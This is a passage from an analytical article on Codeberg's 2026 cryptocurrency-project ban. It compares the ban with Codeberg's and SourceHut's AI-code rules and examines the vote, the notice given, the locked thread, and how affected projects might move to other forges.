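| Stated reason | Unclear copyright and few safeguards against harmful code; the blog post adds cost, collaboration and trust | Harm to Codeberg's reputation |
| Definition | Projects consisting mostly of AI-written code, with no threshold for "mostly" | None for "cryptocurrency related" |
| Published guidance | A blog post with examples of unaffected, tolerated and possibly unwelcome projects | A reference to defnull's comment in a locked thread |
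| Promised enforcement | No mass deletion within days, no full list of repositories at the start and little automatic scanning | No promise on the blog; defnull expected moderators to remove only the worst offenders |

The AI-code clause is still unclear. Ronacher could not say how much of several recent projects AI had written, and expected the rule to be hard to enforce. The guidelines also overlap. If a project has a devoted community but its maintainers rely heavily on AI, it fits the descriptions of both the unaffected projects and those that may have to leave, and a moderator would have to decide which description matters more.

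Moderators will also find AI use hard to detect. In *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*, one participant claimed that a similar policy at IzzyOnDroid, another catalogue of Android apps, had greatly slowed the admission of new apps because developers can so easily hide their use of AI.

Cryptocurrency software is much easier to recognise, so Codeberg has less excuse for leaving the term undefined. It wrote several paragraphs on how its rules apply to AI, where the boundaries are harder to draw. A similar paragraph on wallets, student projects and general cryptographic libraries would have answered most of the questions in the thread.

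Developers can comply with the other rule and stay by writing more of their code themselves. On the broad reading, the cryptocurrency clause excludes a Bitcoin wallet however it is written, so its owner can comply only by leaving. That makes the clause the harsher of the two rules for anyone it covers, and one would expect Codeberg to have explained it at least as carefully.

### A wallet with many contributors

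The cryptocurrency clause has no blog post of its own, so its supporters might borrow from Codeberg's post about AI. In it, Codeberg described itself as "a place for people to collaborate and improve software together" and said it did not want to store single-use programs that nobody would ever look at again.

Suppose twenty people have maintained a free Bitcoin wallet for ten years. They review each other's changes by hand, answer bug reports and use an ordinary amount of storage. This project would be almost exactly what Codeberg says it wants. It would meet the standard in the blog post better than the many one-person projects Codeberg hosts without complaint.

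マリウス disputed the standard itself, arguing that most free-software developers work alone and that a small tool has to work, and ideally comes with a licence and some instructions, but doesn't need a community. Codeberg partly accepts this, since it expects to tolerate scripts that would never attract a community. If マリウス is right, the wallet's developers have even less to show to justify hosting it.

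Supporters could look for a better argument in the bylaws, which require the association to work selflessly and bar anyone from receiving financial benefits from it that don't serve its purposes. They might argue that free hosting for a new token subsidises its founders, who hope to sell coins to the public. This extends DeVault's point about incentives, so it is also weak when applied to wallets. If supporters applied it to every project that makes money, it would also count against ordinary commercial free software, since free licences permit commercial use and many companies publish free software.

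A more plausible argument is that Codeberg needs a good reputation to do its work. If donors or volunteers left because they associated the site with scams, Codeberg would have less money and labour for everything else. An association may reasonably give up some projects to protect the rest. But nobody has shown that any donors or volunteers left, or threatened to leave, because of a wallet. Codeberg would also have to count the people it loses by banning wallets, such as the developer of the CBOR toolkit.

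Critics can even draw an argument from the preamble to the bylaws. The founders wanted to stop volunteers from surrendering control of free software to commercial platforms. If the wallet's maintainers have to leave Codeberg and choose GitHub for convenience, the ban will have caused what the association exists to prevent. Codeberg might accept that result for the sake of a greater good, but it should be able to say what that good is.

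### SourceHut's openly political reasons

SourceHut justified its restrictions on AI more frankly than Codeberg justified its cryptocurrency ban. When it announced them in August 2026, SourceHut first gave practical reasons much like Codeberg's, saying that projects written mostly by AI waste time on its test servers, grow large and are often abandoned. It then admitted that politics and ethics mattered more.

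SourceHut chose this cause because it considers itself expert in software development. It judged AI by its mission "to make free software better", and found that companies take open-source code, ignore its licence terms and charge people for what their systems produce from it. It cited chardet, a library that someone rewrote with AI to escape its licence obligations. It conceded that AI finds real bugs and has made open-source software more robust, but concluded that the damage to the climate, workers and democracy outweighs the benefits of AI-assisted coding.

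Much of this is open to dispute, and SourceHut's expertise doesn't obviously extend to the climate or the labour market. But SourceHut has given its reasons, so a developer can reply that a particular AI system uses little electricity, or that its makers respect licences.

SourceHut prohibits software with generative AI features and "original content" written with generative AI, including code, bug reports and emails. The second ban is limited to original content so that people can keep copies of large projects with looser policies, such as the Linux kernel, and prepare their own changes there. Developers may also ask an AI system to look for security flaws and then write the fix themselves, though SourceHut discourages this.

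SourceHut gave two weeks' notice before the rule applied to new projects. Existing projects may stay if they stop using AI in future work, and SourceHut promised to act against anyone who harasses developers for past AI use. It won't run detection software or search for people who use AI secretly, but it will suspend people it catches lying. A developer who reads the announcement knows fairly well what to expect, which is most of what Ronacher meant by predictability.

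Codeberg could have defended its cryptocurrency clause by saying, as DeVault did, that cryptocurrency exploits people in hardship and that the association wants no part in it. Wallet developers would have disagreed, but they could have answered with evidence about their own projects, which is much harder when the charge is harm to reputation.

An association of more than a thousand people can't explain a decision as candidly as a small company can, since its members may vote the same way for different reasons. This only partly excuses Codeberg. The proposal for the AI-code clause included two reasons, which members voted on together with the rule, and the cryptocurrency proposal could have included its reasons too.

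## Did users have a fair say, and what can excluded projects do?

The public had about six days to read the cryptocurrency proposal before voting began, and most people with a Codeberg account could not vote on it. Supporters say that anyone who cares enough can join the association, and that most hosts change their terms without asking anybody. The dispute is mostly about whether a vote among members makes up for poor notice to everyone else.

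### How a proposal becomes a rule

Any member may submit a proposal to the annual assembly. Under Codeberg's bylaws, the presidium sends an invitation at least six weeks before the meeting, listing the proposals received so far. Members can submit more until two weeks before the meeting, and the assembly may agree to consider later ones as urgent. The assembly approves the terms of use by simple majority. No minimum number of members has to take part, and a tie counts as a rejection.

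The known dates don't fit this timetable well. The cryptocurrency pull request dates from 2 July. If voting on it opened with the AI ballots, around 8 July, the deadline for ordinary proposals had passed by 24 June at the latest. Either the executive board received the proposal before the public could see it, or the assembly accepted it late. If the board received it early, members may have known about it before other users did.

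The assembly meets online, and only members can attend. One member who was entitled to vote on the amendments later said each proposal got a short presentation and a few minutes of questions. Members could ask for clarification, but the text was already final. This member tried to ask whether AI-generated projects put a load on Codeberg's servers, but phrased the question badly and got an answer about bots that copy the site. The member thought written comments on the pull request would have allowed a much better discussion, and didn't know how many of the association's members had attended.

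That is one person's account, and its example concerns AI. But there was also little written discussion of the cryptocurrency proposal. In traeai's copy of the thread, only three comments appear before the result was announced, and all three are about the wording, not whether the ban is a good idea. Almost everything critics said about wallets, students and cryptographic libraries came too late to influence the vote.

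After the meeting, each voting member received an email with a personal code and a link to the ballot, where they could agree, disagree or abstain. The system counted votes without recording who cast them. The email about AI-generated code briefly summarised the motion as disallowing vibe-coded projects and linked to the full text. If the cryptocurrency email was similar, some members may have voted on a phrase like "disallow cryptocurrency projects" without noticing the words "such as" in the clause.

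The AI ballots stayed open for 14 days, the shortest period the bylaws allow for remote votes on proposals that affect members' rights or duties. Members must have the documents at least two weeks before such a vote ends. A commenter in the thread said that accepted changes apply immediately and that a later vote can amend or revoke them.

The presidium told unhappy members to propose a reversal at the next assembly, which should take place in the first half of 2027. It didn't mention that members can force an extraordinary assembly sooner. In an association of more than 1,000 members, this takes a written demand, with reasons, from 100 of them. That number seems plausible because 144 members opposed the AI-code clause, although the number who opposed the cryptocurrency clause is unknown.

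### Voters and users

By Codeberg's count, 786 people could vote in late 2025, when the site had more than 200,000 registered accounts, or at least 254 for each voter. Codeberg's *Monthly Report February 2020* (2020) listed 45 voting members and 1,953 users, about 43 users for each voter. Many of the 200,000 accounts must be dormant or spam, so the comparison exaggerates the change, but voting membership has clearly not kept up with the site's growth.

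Turnout has fallen too. When the association changed its bylaws in 2019, also through a pull request and a poll, Codeberg reported 28 votes in favour, none against and four abstentions. About 84 per cent of its 38 active members voted, compared with around half in the AI-code ballot of 2026. Members now use a procedure that suited a few dozen people who mostly knew each other to decide what hundreds of thousands of accounts may publish.

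Only people with an active Codeberg membership can vote in its polls, though one commenter in the thread believed that anyone could have voted in this one. According to Codeberg, membership costs at least 24 euros a year and is meant for active contributors to free software. People with little money can ask to pay 12 euros. A wallet developer can easily afford this, so one angry commenter was unfair to describe the voters as a closed elite. But being able to join did not help anyone who first heard of the proposal after the vote.

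The executive board may also refuse a membership applicant without giving reasons, and the applicant's only remedy is to ask the assembly for a final decision. The association has a good reason to keep this power. Suppose the cryptocurrency clause won by the same margin as the AI-code clause, 358 to 144. Then 215 new members who opposed it could overturn it, at a total cost of 5,160 euros a year, which a single company with a token to sell could pay. But if the board used its power to keep out opponents of the clause, the advice to join and vote would be worth much less.

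### Notice

マリウス accepts that an assembly is more process than most platforms offer, but objects mainly that Codeberg put up its banner only after the matter was settled. An earlier banner linking to a discussion or a poll would have been enough. This is the critics' best procedural complaint, because Codeberg could have met it just by showing the same banner two weeks sooner, and members would still have had the exclusive right to vote.

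Codeberg did more to inform and consult users about policy changes in 2025 than it did about the cryptocurrency ban. It emailed all users about the new privacy policy that took effect that October, and it loosened its licence rule after "long discussions" with members and the wider community. Users could lose their hosting under the cryptocurrency clause, so there was a stronger reason to consult them about it than about a rule that let more projects in.

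Other hosts have handled similar changes differently:

| Change | Whom the host consulted | Who decided | Notice before it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeberg's cryptocurrency clause, 2026 | Members at the assembly, and anyone who happened to find the pull request | Members | None after the vote |
| SourceHut's cryptocurrency ban, 2022 | Nobody, as far as its announcement shows | The company | Two months |
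| SourceHut's AI ban, 2026 | Its users, in a public discussion the week before | Staff | Two weeks |
| Mastodon's new terms, 2026 | Its users, who could comment on a draft from October 2025 | The organisation | At least a month |

SourceHut has to notify every user when it changes its terms, and DeVault said in 2022 that it groups changes together to avoid sending too many annoying emails. In 2026, SourceHut summarised its users' views on AI as strong support for restrictions, but said the decision belonged to its staff. Projects that want to keep using AI must leave, but they have no fixed deadline, and staff will help them plan the move. Kollmann reported that Mastodon adopted the comments on its draft that it considered "both legally correct and useful".

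SourceHut's users had less power than Codeberg's members but were better informed than Codeberg's users. For a developer in an unpopular minority, advance notice is probably more useful than a vote. The developer would likely lose the vote, but two months' warning gives a wallet's contributors time to move their work and tell people where it has gone. Codeberg's procedure does let opponents win later by persuading other members, whereas SourceHut's users can only try to persuade the company.

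Under the narrow reading of Codeberg's clause, the lack of notice matters less, because only scammers and similar users have to leave, and they aren't owed two months' notice. But the public learned of that reading from a comment in the thread, after the banner had gone up. Codeberg told developers who rely heavily on AI that they need not move right away, but published no such reassurance for people with cryptocurrency projects.

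### Locking the thread

The presidium locked the thread over apparent brigading. Nearly all the comments since the result had come from people the site labelled first-time contributors. One of them had suggested a lock to prevent a flame war, but also doubted that the proposal was a good idea.

The label is misleading, however. It means that a person had not contributed to the repository where Codeberg keeps its rules, and few ordinary users would have had a reason to. The developers of DirectDemocracy and the CBOR toolkit had this label, but both had projects on Codeberg and were among the people the decision affected most. The lock stopped a hostile crowd, but it also closed the most visible place where affected users were asking what the rule meant. The voting was already over, so the outsiders couldn't have influenced the result.

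Discussion continued in Codeberg's public chat room, according to a participant in *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*. Codeberg also holds an online meeting every Tuesday evening where anyone may join and raise a question. Both are useful to a developer who wants a quick answer, but neither gives other developers a permanent page where they can find that answer later.

### What projects have done since

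Ronacher predicted that under the AI-code clause "the center will leave", apparently meaning developers who neither reject AI nor hand everything over to it. So far there is little evidence of an exodus over either clause.

The best-known departure is that of Helium, a web browser whose developers removed their mirrors from Codeberg. Sudhanshu K's report mentions both the cryptocurrency and AI-code bans, but does not establish which one led them to leave, or whether either would have been enough by itself. The AI-code ban was more likely their practical concern, since a web browser is not ordinarily a cryptocurrency project, but they may also have objected on principle. Leaving was easy because the main copies of their code were elsewhere.

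The CBOR toolkit's author and マリウス also said they would leave. マリウス planned to look into running an independent public code host, and stressed that the reason was the lack of warning, not the bans. Neither reported being asked to go by a moderator, and both acted on their own reading of the clause or out of distrust, so a rule can drive projects away before anyone enforces it.

*Haskell on Codeberg* warned about the two bans, but some Haskell programmers moved to Codeberg anyway. GHCup, which installs Haskell tools, and its graphical version moved soon afterwards. People who replied complained that Codeberg was slow and that its search failed for visitors who hadn't logged in, but nobody argued about cryptocurrency. Reliability probably matters far more to most programmers choosing a forge than a clause that doesn't affect them.

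As of early December 2026, no documented case has turned up of Codeberg removing a cryptocurrency project under the clause, an owner appealing a removal, or an established wallet or token project leaving because of the clause. In late October, the newest post on Codeberg's blog was still the July one about AI. The lack of known cases fits defnull's forecast that there would be no purge, but it is weak evidence because moderators could delete a small repository without outsiders noticing, and its owner might prefer not to publicize the removal.

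### Moving elsewhere

An excluded project can move to GitHub or GitLab, join another public forge, or run its own. Moving to GitHub or GitLab is free and quick, and both companies accept legitimate wallet projects. But many of Codeberg's users joined to get away from GitHub, and GitHub is not always safe for contributors. In June 2026, TheBlueMatt wrote that at least three or four newcomers to the Lightning Development Kit had made legitimate contributions with some help from AI, and that GitHub had immediately banned them and deleted their submissions.

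Supporters of the ban usually recommend the last option, since Forgejo is free. Bitcoin developers discussed this option in a thread that TheBlueMatt started on 21 June, eleven days before the date of Codeberg's cryptocurrency proposal. They wanted to leave GitHub because of its outages and bans, and nobody mentioned Codeberg. Their cost estimates are therefore not a reaction to the clause.

Developers disagreed about how much work running a public server would take. A maintainer of Bitcoin Core, the main program for running Bitcoin's network, warned that it would in effect need a full-time administrator. TheBlueMatt replied that rust-bitcoin, a group that writes Bitcoin software in the programming language Rust, was already running a Forgejo server that Bitcoin Core could share. Another developer had once set up a copy of Bitcoin Core's project on GitLab's software and found it "pretty maintenance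 intensive" for something that people weren't actively using.

Code is easy to move because every copy of a Git repository normally includes the full history. Bug reports and discussions are harder. Forgejo could import them from GitHub once but could not keep them up to date, so a developer couldn't simply maintain a second site as a standby. One contributor worked around this for Bitcoin Core by modifying Forgejo to read an existing archive of the project's discussions, which produced a read-only copy that updates every hour. Someone developing a wallet alone is unlikely to have such an archive, or a colleague willing to make those changes.

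Automated testing causes more trouble. Forgejo's test instructions are almost identical to GitHub's, but somebody has to provide the computers to run the tests. Bitcoin Core had once run its own Linux test machines without any downtime, but its developers still preferred to rent them to avoid the upkeep. Tests for Windows and macOS were harder still. A month into the discussion, rust-bitcoin's server ran neither, and TheBlueMatt hoped to run them on machines rented from Amazon.

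By then TheBlueMatt was more optimistic, partly because the AI assistant Claude had written small improvements to Forgejo in about half an hour each and moved old comments that the import had misplaced. The warning about a full-time administrator may become less accurate as such tools improve, but somebody still has to pay for the server, respond when it fails and deal with spam.

The work of running a server also depends on how open it is. One participant in the Haskell discussion wanted to receive bug reports but refused to let strangers create accounts on a private server. A closed server takes little work to run, but users who notice a security flaw in a wallet can't report it there. An open server attracts the same spammers that Codeberg's volunteers fight every week. Sharing a server, as the Bitcoin developers plan to, spreads that work among several projects and is probably the best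 choice for wallets that already have an active team. Another public forge makes more sense for a student's experiment. SourceHut, which won't host cryptocurrency projects itself, links to a list of public Forgejo sites.

TheBlueMatt, whose project lost access to GitHub's test service during a release, strongly advised others to move before they have to. The advice also suits honest wallet developers on Codeberg, who can probably stay for now but could keep a copy of their code and discussions elsewhere in case a future presidium abandons the narrow reading.

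A wallet developer with a private server would still depend on a registrar, the company that registers its web address. On 18 November 2026, Codeberg (2026) announced that its address, codeberg.org, had disappeared from its account at its registrar, NameSilo. Codeberg had not forgotten to renew the address and found no suspicious logins, and it began preparing a substitute at codeberg.eu. The site was offline for hours, apparently because of an email from the United States, according to heise online's *GitHub-Alternative gesperrt* (2026). Codeberg lost its address even though it owns most of its machines. Nothing links the outage to the cryptocurrency clause.
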